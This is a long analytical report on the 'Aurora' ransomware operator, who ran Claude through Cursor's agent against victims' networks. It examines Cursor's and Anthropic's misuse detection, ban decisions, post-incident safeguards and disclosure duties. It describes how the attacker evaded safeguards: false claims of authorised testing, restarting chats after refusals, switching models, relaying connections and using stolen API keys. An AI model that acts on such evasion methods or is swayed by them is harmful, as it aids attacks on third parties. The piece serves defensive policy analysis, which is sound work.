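Aurora's group used models from four developers, so Anthropic could have seen only some of its work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that capable attackers may choose other models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Cursor users can switch models from a menu.

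If Cursor attached the same anonymous identifier to every request from an account, Anthropic could recognise a repeat offender without learning who it was. Anthropic could then group the account's sessions, count the refusals and ask Cursor to investigate. It is unknown whether Cursor attaches such an identifier. Its published privacy documents mention sending providers "limited telemetry" (technical data about use), but do not specify whether this includes a user identifier.

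### What the privacy settings withhold

Cursor's Privacy Mode setting is on by default for teams. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, when the setting is off, Cursor may store prompts, code and editor actions, and may share prompts with the provider whose model the user selects. Cursor exempts accounts created before 15 October 2025 from that sharing.

When Privacy Mode is on, Cursor does not train on the customer's data, and zero data retention agreements cover the providers. Cursor and the providers may still run classifiers and may store a conversation for investigation if a classifier flags it. They can therefore still notice misuse as it happens, and Privacy Mode mainly makes it harder to investigate misuse that nobody noticed at the time. If Aurora's operator had the setting on and no classifier flagged the sessions, Anthropic would probably have had no copies to search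 when Gambit published its findings in August.

During the attacks, in May 2026, Cursor told users in its documentation that providers could not store their data in Privacy Mode. By August, it promised only that nobody would train on their code. The May wording may have left out an existing exception for flagged conversations, so it does not prove that Anthropic had to discard them. Nothing links the change in wording to Aurora.

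Even without stored prompts, the companies could have investigated afterward. Gambit and CloudSEK had the operator's own copies of the chats, and Cursor could have compared the session times with its usage logs. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic is known to have asked for the copies.

The current policies are also newer than the attacks. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a version of the privacy policy dated 11 October 2026. The two changes it marks as important concern payment data and advertising, which suggests that the rules on detecting abuse changed little during the period it covers.

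### Terms between Cursor and the providers

Users who choose Claude in Cursor must follow both Cursor's and Anthropic's rules. Cursor's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits hacking and getting around safeguards without Cursor's written consent, and requires users to follow the model provider's policy. Aurora's operator broke these rules, at least as they now stand, so either company would have had grounds to act. Cursor's *Terms of Service* let it suspend an account without notice, and it owes no refund to a user it removes for a violation. Users who think a suspension was a mistake can appeal by email.

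Cursor and Anthropic's duties to each other are much less clear, because neither company is known to have published the contract under which Cursor offers Claude. Outsiders cannot tell whether Cursor has to report misuse, identify a user when Anthropic asks, or close an account that Anthropic has flagged. OpenAI said of its own arrangement that it typically uses custom contracts with large partners to ensure that they follow its terms and that the integration "provides for safety at scale". It did not publish the clauses, and Anthropic's contract may differ.

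Anthropic requires Cursor to restrict access by location. A reply in the forum thread *Anthropic's Models Disappearing in Pro Account* explains that Anthropic blocks all its models in some regions and that Cursor cannot work around this. Claude disappears from the menu for users in those regions, while models with different regional rules remain. According to Cursor's *Regions*, connecting a personal key may not help, because the provider can still reject requests from those regions.

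Cursor judges location by IP address. In *Why am I being informed that the model is unavailable*, a forum thread with test results from March 2026, a reply warned a user in Japan that Cursor would block some models if the connection ran through a restricted country such as China. A user in a restricted country should likewise be able to appear to connect from a permitted one. Aurora's operator already used relay servers to reach victims and could have hidden the connection to Cursor similarly. The operator's location is unknown, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's regional rules should have blocked these sessions.

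A regional block doesn't mean that the provider has found misuse. A reply in the thread *This model provider doesn't serve your region* offered affected customers a refund for the current month. Such a block can keep a criminal in an unsupported country from using Claude, but it doesn't stop one who connects from a permitted country, and it leaves the Cursor account open.

### The accounts Anthropic banned

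Anthropic's largest published study of its own bans, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers the year before Aurora's sessions. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found them through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

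Most of the users wanted help preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3 percent) used AI to write malware. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, or going from one machine to others inside a breached network. Fewer than 12 used it with the remote login services that intruders often rely on for this.

Judging by the sessions that became public, Aurora's operator belonged to the smaller group, because the agent worked inside networks that the operator could already enter. Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the possible harm. The 54 accounts averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. The researchers learned little from the number of techniques a person used. A company looking for people like Aurora's operator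 would therefore do better to check whether a session involves work inside a live network than to count suspicious requests.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards more dangerous use, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. Their sample is biased because it contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and understood well enough to classify, so it cannot show how many Anthropic missed. Lateral movement may look rare partly because it is harder to detect or to tell apart from authorised testing. They also do not report how long the accounts were active before Anthropic banned them.

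Anthropic used the results to update its classifiers, so that they look for the most dangerous users, and to expand its probes, which are additional detectors for signs of high-risk behaviour. It was also developing ways to recognise an agent that carries out many steps by itself, or that decides where to go next in a network. These signs would fit some of Aurora's sessions, but the changes were not a response to the case. Anthropic described them on 3 June, almost two weeks after the last of the 28 and long before the case became public.

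The study does not mention Cursor or any other third-party product. It covers Anthropic's chatbot, Claude Code and the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses Claude. Cursor's traffic also arrives through an API, so the investigators could in principle have noticed some of it. But the study counts accounts that Anthropic banned, and an ordinary Cursor user has no Anthropic account. Aurora's recovered sessions cannot be among the cases anyway, because they began on 8 April, after the study period ended.

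### Deciding whom to ban

A classifier that is right most of the time can still flag mostly innocent users if few users are criminals. In an invented example, 100,000 accounts do security work and 100 of them are malicious. The classifier flags 90 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. That gives 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so a company that banned every flagged account would remove about 11 honest customers for each malicious one.

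It could instead have people review the flags. At half an hour per account, the 1,089 reviews would take one person nearly 14 working weeks, during which an intruder could do a lot of damage.

The company could also wait until the classifier has flagged two sessions from the same account. If the errors are independent, meaning that a false flag in one session makes another no more likely, an honest account has a 1 percent of 1 percent chance, or 0.01 percent, of being flagged twice. That would leave about 10 honest accounts and 81 malicious ones, so about 89 percent of the flagged accounts would be malicious. However, the company would miss 19 malicious accounts instead of 10, and the 81 it catches would have time for a second session.

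The improvement depends almost entirely on each flag on a user being independent of the others, which is a poor assumption for penetration testers. If a classifier flags a tester on Monday for searching a client's network for passwords, it will probably do so again on Tuesday, because such searches are part of the job. Mishcon de Reya found in its own tests that legitimate security professionals set off the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model during routine work. The table shows how the invented example changes when some honest users are flagged repeatedly.

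| Rule and assumption | Malicious accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged session | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Two flagged sessions, independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Two flagged sessions, with 500 honest testers flagged 90% of the time | 81 | 408 | 17% |
| Two flagged sessions, with the same 999 honest accounts flagged every time | 81 | 999 | 7.5% |

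In the third row, the other honest users have a lower error rate, so a single session still produces 999 false flags. Just 500 testers, half a percent of all accounts, remove most of the benefit. In the last row, the second flag does not help clear honest users.

A company learns more from a second piece of evidence if it comes from a source other than the same kind of work. The account might share a payment card with one that the company has already banned, or connect in a way that contradicts what the user claims. The best evidence would often come from the target. If Cursor or Anthropic had noticed Aurora's sessions, either could have asked one of the companies under attack whether it had ordered a test. Asking takes time and may require disclosing a customer's activity, but an honest tester's client can confirm that it ordered the work. Until it gets an answer, the company investigating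 could pause the agent's work on live networks and leave ordinary coding available, which would harm a wrongly flagged user less than a ban.

### Cutting off access

Only Cursor could have blocked Aurora's operator from every model Cursor offered at once. If Anthropic had blocked the operator's requests, the operator could have switched to Composer or another model. A provider can also stop supplying Cursor altogether, but this punishes all of Cursor's users and is useless against one criminal. OpenAI's plan to do so in November was unrelated to Aurora and did not last. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported in early December that a new deal would keep OpenAI's models in the product, now named Grok Build.

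A banned user might sign up again. Cursor's terms bar anyone it has previously suspended or removed from having an account, but to find the new account, Cursor needs to keep some information about the old one. Slack's *Data retention policy* entry for Cursor's app lists fraud prevention among the reasons for keeping data longer than usual. Anthropic's September report on misuse describes people who switched between accounts, used foreign phone numbers and connected through services that hid their IP addresses, so a company that compared only names and addresses would miss many of them.

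Stolen API keys make the problem harder. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the customer to charge. Anyone who copies the key can use Claude at that customer's expense, and their requests appear to come from the customer. In the September report, Anthropic describes several attackers who used stolen keys.

A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only other people's keys. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 known targets. A scanner the hacktivist had built searched publicly available software packages for exposed keys and checked which ones worked. Another program rotated among the working keys, so that the hacktivist's requests blended in with the owners' requests. Banning any one of the owners would have hurt an innocent customer and left the hacktivist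 with the remaining keys.

For about three weeks, the ShinyHunters affiliates used a key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The Russian-speaking extortionist in the report tricked an AI company's automated testing system into exposing its keys, then switched to them automatically while still attacking that company and others. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers in both cases and did not break into its own systems.

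When a provider discovers such a theft, it can cancel the key and let the owner create a new one instead of banning the customer. But the thieves may be able to steal the replacement too. One criminal scheme in the report offered cheap access to AI models through software that secretly copied login details from the buyer's computer. If someone reset a stolen login, the software could copy the new one and send it to the thieves. Providers therefore also need to notice when a customer's key is suddenly used for something different, such as when a key for a shop's chatbot is used to try to break into another company. Such a change is easier to spot when a customer's requests are usually alike than with Cursor, whose users do all kinds of programming and some legitimate security testing.

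Cursor also lets users connect their own API keys. Requests made with those keys still pass through Cursor's servers. If someone connected a stolen Anthropic key, Cursor would see the thief's account and Anthropic would see the key owner's, so the two companies would have to compare records to notice the mismatch. There is no evidence that Aurora's operator used a stolen key or Cursor account. Neither Gambit nor CloudSEK is known to have published who registered the account or how the operator paid for it.

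## Changing the safeguards afterwards

Anthropic and Cursor both changed their products between late August and early December 2026, but neither company linked any of the changes to Aurora. No new safeguard from SpaceX itself is publicly known. A change is good evidence of a response only if it came after the Reuters story of 27 August and the company gave the attacks as a reason. A change that would have hindered Aurora's operator could still have been routine.

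| Change | Timing | Likely effect on sessions like Aurora's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Announced 1 September after months of preparation, public beta in November | Little, because it serves organisations and sends the alerts to them |
| Cursor's automatic security review of code | 23 September | None, because it looks for flaws in customers' own software |
| New tiers of verified access at Anthropic | 6 October | None, because the operator did not need verified access |
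| Cursor's security checks on apps before publication | 5 November | None, because the operator was not publishing apps |
| End of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's platforms | Notice on 30 September, shutdown on 30 November | Would have forced the operator to use another model |

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, and Kovacs reported on it the next day. The system addresses a weakness in the older safeguards for customers with zero data retention. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that those safeguards screen each request by itself, so they can miss an attack made up of steps that look harmless separately. They would also work poorly against someone like Aurora's operator, who responded to refusals by starting a new conversation.

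Anthropic first dealt with this by keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days when a customer uses a "Mythos-class" model, which includes the Fable models. The rule has been in force since 9 June. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives as one reason that some attackers send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work, a pattern that appears only when someone compares the requests. Banks and other regulated firms found the rule hard to accept.

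Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets these firms store their prompts and Claude's replies in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen credentials. If they find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor replies, and the customer's security team investigates. No Anthropic employee reads the conversations. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer therefore has to provide the staff to handle the alerts.

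The November beta covers Anthropic's own developer platform and Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. The system matters most for the Fable models, because the 30-day rule does not apply to other models such as Sonnet 4.5. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives only general reasons for the system. It describes attempted misuse over "the last few months", from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it involving credentials stolen from business customers, but does not mention Cursor or Aurora. Anthropic had developed the system with more than 100 customers and consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100, which it could not have done in the five days after the Reuters story. OpenAI was working on the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI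 previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described OpenAI's version on 19 August. Anthropic may have learned of Aurora's sessions before the public did, but nothing in the announcement suggests that they influenced the design.

Cursor is not known to use the system. Anthropic said in September that it was still working to support other companies' products, and that it would do so only where they serve eligible customers. Two other makers of coding agents, Cognition and Factory, endorsed the plan in the announcement.

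Even if Cursor joined, the benefit would depend on who received the alerts. Cursor could match an alert to an account and close the account. A company that uses Cursor could catch a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen login. But if the customer is the attacker, sending them the alert would only warn them, so the design does much less to protect outsiders from a customer who wants to harm them.

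A 30-day store would also have been more useful during the attacks than afterwards. On 21 May, the last day of the 28 sessions, it would have held everything since about 21 April. By 20 June, two months before the Reuters story, it would have deleted even the final session unless an automated system had flagged it. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention, so it could still have a record if a classifier flagged Aurora's sessions.

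### Newer and older Claude models

Anthropic puts the most safeguards on its strongest models. Fable has additional ones, particularly against cyber and biological misuse. The Opus and Sonnet models have a different set, which Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described in July. Anthropic blocks requests that almost always help criminals, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. It also blocks work that can help either attackers or defenders, such as exploiting a vulnerability, unless the user has verified access.

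These blocks had therefore reached the cheaper Sonnet line before the attacks became public. The July description does not list the Sonnet versions they covered, but the models in the verified access programme suggest an answer, because the programme exists to relax the blocks. Until October, Anthropic listed Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and Sonnet 5 in that programme, and the new tiers start with even later models. Sonnet 4.5 was on neither list, which suggests that it never had the blocks. Anthropic is not known to have added them to Sonnet 4.5 after August.

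| Claude models | Cyber safeguards | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2 | Additional safeguards | Active |
| Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 | Blocks on criminal and dual-use requests | Active |
| Sonnet 5, 5.5 | The same blocks | Active |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Blocks not confirmed | Active until at least February 2027 |
| Haiku 4.5, 5.5 | Blocks not confirmed | Active |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Blocks not confirmed | Retired 30 November |

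Of the changes, the retirement of Sonnet 4.5 would have affected the sessions most directly, since requests to a retired model fail. But Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company retires models to make room for new ones, and the dates fit a routine retirement. Counting from the dates in their technical names, Sonnet 3.7 lasted 12 months, Sonnet 4 lasted 13 and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14. If Anthropic had withdrawn Sonnet 4.5 because of Aurora, it would probably have done so sooner. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the versions they run, so the model may still be available through them.

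A tool maker can drop a model before the provider shuts it down. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop Sonnet 4.5 on 1 September, three months before Anthropic's shutdown. That decision also came before the Reuters story, so it was not a response to the attacks either. Tech Dev Notes recorded in June that Cursor's documentation had a page for Sonnet 4.5, but it is unclear when Cursor removed the model from its menu.

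Older models matter because an attacker needs only one model that will help. An attacker blocked by Opus 5.5 can try Sonnet 4.6, and a provider that improves only its newest models leaves that option open while it still sells the old ones. Anthropic could argue that older models are less capable and so help attackers less. That argument is stronger for finding new software flaws than for the familiar tasks that Sonnet 4.5 carried out for Aurora's operator.

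Withdrawing old models early, however, forces businesses to retest their software with a replacement and prevents researchers from repeating earlier studies. A provider could instead run its newer classifiers on requests to older models, since classifiers that examine text can be added without retraining the model. This would block more legitimate security work, including work by testers who chose an older model because the new ones refused too much. It also would not affect other developers' models.

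### What changed in Cursor

Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes*, a collection of Cursor's announcements, contains nothing on abuse monitoring, identity checks or security-testing policy between 2 September and 6 November. Most of the notes describe ways to give agents more work. Projects, launched on 10 September, lets one agent direct thousands of others for months at a time. In October, Cursor began letting users control the agents on their computers from a phone.

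The new features with "security" in their names protect customers' software. Security Reviewer examines proposed changes to a program and reports flaws that an attacker could exploit. The checks Cursor added in November look for exposed passwords and similar mistakes before a user publishes an app. Neither feature checks whether the user is attacking someone else.

Cursor also cut about 66 percent of its system prompt, the standing instructions it sends to the model with each request. It said that newer models no longer needed so much direction on matters such as using tools and avoiding unwanted emojis. It did not say whether the prompt contains, or ever contained, rules about hacking.

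The documentation changes that Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* logged from 11 August to 23 September follow the same pattern. Large organisations can now restrict the network connections of Grok Bot, a new assistant that carries out tasks on a cloud computer, and require automatic review of its actions. They can also export conversations with some of Cursor's agents to their own monitoring systems. An employer could use these controls against a dishonest employee, but no employer can switch them on for someone who runs their own account.

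The safeguards may have changed after these dates. Cursor's terms may have changed too, but no dated comparison of them is available. Cursor had also committed to regular outside testing before the attacks became public. Moras, writing for Cursor, said that it must be tested at least quarterly to keep its certification under AIUC-1, a security standard for AI agents. The standard changes every quarter and includes requirements for coding agents. A test since August could have covered misuse by a customer, but Cursor has not announced one that did.

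### Approval prompts and sandboxes

Cursor has two features that might seem likely to stop an attack. An approval prompt asks the user before the agent runs a command. A sandbox runs commands in a restricted environment to limit the damage they can do. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that on a Mac, sandboxed commands can change files only in the user's project and a temporary folder, and cannot use the network. The agent has to ask the user for any further access.

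Cursor combined the two in a feature called Auto-review, which reached the command-line version on 22 June, after the 28 sessions but before the Reuters story. According to Cursor's *CLI Changelog* (2026), commands the user has approved in advance run immediately, others run in the sandbox if possible, and the rest go to a classifier.

These safeguards work well for an honest user whose agent makes a mistake or follows malicious instructions hidden in a file. That user has every reason to reject a command that would delete the wrong folder or send private code to a stranger. Aurora's operator wanted the agent to do harm, and so had no reason to say no when asked to approve a command that would search a victim's network. The sandbox has the same weakness, because the attacker can let commands out of it.

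The prompts might have slowed the operator down, since the agent needed many commands for each task. They would not have protected the victims, who have no say in what the agent does. To protect victims, Cursor would need a rule that it enforces on its own servers and that users cannot change, such as requiring verified access for work inside live networks. A classifier that judges whether a command is safe for the user's computer would need a different purpose, because a command that is safe for that computer can still harm the one it targets.

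### One owner for the tool and the model

Claude remained in Cursor after SpaceX took over. Cursor added documentation pages for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. During the same weeks, it also added Grok 4.7 and models from Google and Meta. There is no known later announcement that Claude was leaving Cursor.

The two new Claude models also differ in what data Anthropic may keep. Customers who use Privacy Mode need an administrator's approval for Fable 5.1, probably because of the 30-day rule, while Opus 5.5 works with zero data retention. Users who want less monitoring can therefore choose Opus 5.5, which is still stronger than the model used in Aurora's sessions but has the cyber blocks that Sonnet 4.5 apparently lacked.

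The larger change concerns Grok 4.6, which Cursor added on 12 August. Cursor's documentation describes it as a model from Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. When someone uses Grok or Composer in Cursor, one corporate group controls the account, the tool and the model. Without negotiating with another company, that group could link a suspicious prompt to a payment card, close the account and train the next model to refuse similar requests.

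The group would also lose a second check. When Cursor sends a request to Claude, Anthropic can notice misuse that Cursor has missed or block a request that Cursor would allow. With Grok, a mistake by SpaceX's monitors may go uncorrected, and the only company that can impose a ban is the one that loses revenue from it. Having two companies does not guarantee a better result, though, because the operator in Aurora's sessions got hundreds of malicious operations past both.

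The in-house models may become more popular for reasons unrelated to safety. Cursor bills other developers' models to a separate allowance and adds a charge when its automatic mode selects one of them. If this pricing leads more users to choose Grok or Composer, SpaceX will be solely responsible for a larger share of the activity in Cursor.

Neither SpaceX nor Cursor is known to have explained who monitors these models for misuse. Cursor's documentation on cyber safeguards covers only Claude. No known documentation for Grok or Composer lists prohibited requests or explains whether the people who investigate abuse of Grok can see Cursor's account records.

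## Telling victims, authorities and the public

CloudSEK made the only known effort to warn Aurora's victims. It said in its report that it had begun notifying national cyber-response teams, the victims, or both, and had held publication until 27 August 2026 so that this could proceed. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic has said that it contacted a victim or an authority about the attacks.

Some victims may never have been warned. CloudSEK directed its warnings at organisations that had not yet appeared on Aurora's leak site, which were all but four of the more than twenty in its record. It had not identified a handful of the victims, including the one accessed most recently according to the operator's files, so the organisation that most needed a quick warning may not have received one. In other cases CloudSEK may have told only the national team, which would then have had to find someone at the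 company who would take the message seriously.

Aurora also left little time for warnings. In the fastest case, the victim appeared on the leak site barely two weeks after the operator's recorded access. By late August, a warning could do little to prevent the extortion of a company attacked in April, but the company could still learn from it that a criminal had its passwords.

It is not publicly known whether Gambit warned the victims privately. The eight victims in the second cluster of attacks Gambit described were in Israel, Germany, Austria, Spain, the United States and Argentina, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Unless they also appear in CloudSEK's record, nobody is known to have warned them. Reuters sought comment from the six companies it had identified, so some may have first heard of the chat logs from a journalist.

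### Whether anyone told Cursor or Anthropic

CloudSEK's note on disclosure does not mention Cursor or Anthropic, and no account of Gambit's work mentions Gambit alerting them. A company that heard by July might have closed the account during the attacks, and it could have saved records that it would otherwise have deleted.

But researchers can have a reason to wait before telling Cursor. A sudden ban might have led the operator to check the exposed server and take it offline, along with the files that identified the victims. The researchers could have dealt with this risk by asking Cursor to save its records immediately and close the account after the victims had been notified.

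Sophos's contact with Anthropic in early June is the closest thing to a tip, though it may have concerned a different group. Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, told Help Net Security that the ransomware group in that case was still active, but he would not name it because investigations were continuing. Many of the group's scripts were in Russian, and it had apparently described its work to Claude as authorised security testing, as Aurora's operator did.

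If the group was Aurora, Anthropic heard about it no later than 12 days after the last of the 28 sessions, while the operator was still attacking companies. But Sophos's June findings were about a malware laboratory that used a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, so a tip about that work might not have led Anthropic to the account that Aurora's operator used inside victims' networks. Help Net Security mentions no contact between Sophos and Cursor.

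### What each audience could use

| Audience | Useful information | Who is most likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | When the attack took place, which machines and accounts the agent reached, which passwords it found | Cursor or Anthropic, if either kept the sessions |
| Police and national response teams | Account name, payment details, network addresses, login times | Cursor |
| Other AI companies | Signs that would help them recognise the same person | Cursor and Anthropic |
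| The public | Which safeguards failed, how long the account stayed open, what has changed since | Cursor and Anthropic |

A victim needs details because the right repair depends on what the intruder took. CloudSEK found that the operator had stolen the private key to a security certificate from a victim in the consumer goods sector. Someone with that key can help a fake website pass as the company's own, even after the company changes its passwords. In another case, the operator had working passwords for backup systems, which CloudSEK considers a sign that encryption is about to start. The intrusions at professional and financial firms also exposed clients, who would need their own warnings.

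Cursor and Anthropic could have supplied only part of this. Their records might show which passwords the agent had found, but CloudSEK describes other tools for copying files out of the networks, so the chats would not reliably show what data had been taken. The companies would also need a safe way to warn victims. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to read the victim's email, and a stranger's warning about a break-in looks much like a scam. A phone call from a national response team avoids both problems.

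The payment records for the operator's Cursor account could be the most useful information for the police. CloudSEK and TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, followed two confirmed and two probable ransom payments through a shared laundering network. Investigators could compare the wallets involved with the payment method used for the account. A match, or a card in a real name, could link the attacks to a person. Cursor might require a court order before releasing the records, but it could preserve them and tell the police that they exist.

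AI companies would need to share fairly specific identifying details. Pilling said attackers had posed as authorised testers in several cases over the past year, including attacks on government bodies in Mexico, so that false story alone would not identify Aurora's operator. A reused payment card or an unusual file would be better evidence. Cursor was best placed to start the exchange because the group had used it to access models from four developers.

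The public has had to rely on outside reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1661* lists Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers of the AI involved and names four of the victims, all based on such reports. The companies' own logs might help to show how much the AI contributed to each break-in, which could not be determined from those reports.

### Anthropic's disclosure of August 2025

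A year before the Aurora story, Anthropic disclosed a similar crime involving Claude Code. Briefly's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Cyberattacks Automating Theft and Extortion Across Critical Sectors* reports that the attacker targeted at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The attacker threatened to publish stolen data rather than encrypting files, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic also said the attacker had given the agent standing instructions that carried over from one session to the next.

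Anthropic did not name the victims, and the steps Engadget reported at the time did not include warning them. But readers learned how many organisations the attacker targeted, how the attacker used the product and what Anthropic did about it. Cursor and Anthropic have not published any of these details about Aurora.

Anthropic controlled the accounts in that case and could choose when to publish. In the Aurora case, the operator was a Cursor user, and outsiders published first.

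### Cursor's notices of October and November 2026

Cursor published two detailed notices in the autumn about a breach whose victims were Cursor itself and its users. Nothing connects this breach to Aurora, whose operator was a Cursor user who attacked other companies.

On 29 October, an intruder placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the online store where Cursor users get add-ons. The intruder had not exploited a flaw in Anthropic's product. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the copy was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. It collected information about the user's computer and tried to set up hidden remote access, but this failed on most machines because the copy lacked administrator rights. Cursor estimated that at most 5,000 users were affected.

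The notice is dated the day of the attack, although Cursor later gave 30 October as the publication date. Either way, the public heard within about a day and a half of the removal. Cursor told users how to check their computers, provided programs to remove the malware, and listed technical signs that security teams could search for. It also worked with a hosting company to take the intruder's server offline.

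Cursor's speed made its first notice less accurate. The notice named one tampered version of the extension and said that Cursor had no evidence that others were affected. Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* named two. Someone who had installed the other version and relied on the first notice could have wrongly concluded that their computer was safe.

The update, dated 13 November, also revealed a wider breach. An access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for it, had been exposed. The intruder used the key to copy records of users' sessions with Cursor's agent, mostly from 2025. Some of the records contained login credentials, which let the intruder into other tools that Cursor used and eventually into the extension store. The intruder also reached old source code, some customer support emails and summaries of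 some agent conversations.

Cursor said that the session records came from fewer than 0.05 percent of the users who did not have Privacy Mode on, and that it had notified each of them. It listed a series of repairs:

- It cut off Fireworks's access to its data and moved its models' work elsewhere.
- It replaced credentials across its internal systems, including ones that it had no evidence the intruder had seen.
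- It rebuilt the extension store and checked every other extension in it.
- It hired outside investigators and added automatic searches for exposed passwords and keys.

Cursor last saw activity by the intruder on 1 November, and blocked it. It apologised to the people affected.

Cursor found credentials in the stolen session records, told the customers' administrators which ones to replace, and asked the outside services that had issued the credentials to cancel them. Aurora's victims needed a similar warning, which would have meant searching sessions for stolen passwords and contacting the organisations they belonged to. This would have been harder because those organisations were not Cursor's customers and Cursor may not have kept the sessions.

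The comparison shows that Cursor, under SpaceX's ownership, could investigate a serious incident, contact individuals and publish technical details within about two weeks. Nothing similar followed on Aurora in the more than three months between the Reuters story and early December. A lack of staff or experience therefore doesn't explain the silence well, at least by November.

Cursor may have contacted some of Aurora's victims privately, and it may have learned of the sessions only after the attacks were over, so it did not necessarily neglect them. It also had stronger reasons to speak in October, because its own customers had to remove malware from their computers and would have blamed Cursor for any delay. Aurora's victims had no contract with Cursor. Data breach laws generally require an organisation to report the loss of personal data it was responsible for, so they could apply to Cursor's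 own breach, but in the Aurora case they would mainly bind the companies that the operator had broken into.

### Whether the law required a report

Newer laws require some AI developers to report serious incidents to a government. None of them clearly required a report about Aurora.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Aurora's sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | Almost certainly not covered |
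| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Too early, and probably not covered otherwise |
| The EU's AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Without undue delay | Arguable |

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its duty to report falls on the model's developer, so it could apply to Anthropic, but not Cursor, for sessions that ran on Claude. Whether Sonnet 4.5 passed the threshold is not public. Cursor would have a duty to report only for a model it had trained above the threshold, and it has published no figure that shows whether Composer was. For attacks that ran on Grok, the duty would fall on SpaceX's AI business.

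Even if Sonnet 4.5 is a frontier model, the sessions do not fit any of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, one after someone steals or tampers with the model itself and the other after the developer loses control of it. Another covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but in this case Aurora's operator deceived the model.

The remaining kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is the closest to a cyberattack. Under the law, this means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have carried out the attack without meaningful human oversight. Aurora's operator chose the targets and directed the agent, and nobody has reported deaths. The total damage is unknown, but the ransoms seem to have been far below $1 billion. CloudSEK found 7 bitcoin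 in the wallet that the operator had given one victim for payment, and thought it probably came from several victims.

Developers and members of the public can still report incidents voluntarily. California keeps these reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymised summaries, so the lack of a public report does not show whether Anthropic told the state about Aurora.

New York's law would probably lead to the same result for a similar attack next year. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York amended the law before it was due to take effect so that its definitions closely follow California's. New York's shorter deadline makes no difference to an incident that falls outside those definitions.

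The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, with no fixed amount of damage. Three of the six victims that Reuters identified are in EU countries (Belgium, Germany and Italy), and encrypting a manufacturer's files could arguably count as serious harm to property. But the incident must result directly or indirectly from the AI system, and Reuters could not establish how far Cursor's agent had made the break-ins possible. Any duty would again fall on Anthropic as the model's provider, and only if it knew enough about what had happened to the victims.

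The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency began the inquiry in the summer and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Cursor and SpaceX are not publicly known to be among those companies.

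No public account of the FTC's inquiry mentions Aurora, but a request for documents on safety incidents could cover the case if Anthropic has records of it. The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could examine whether a company misled customers about its safeguards. Such an examination would not by itself create a duty to warn the organisations that Aurora attacked.

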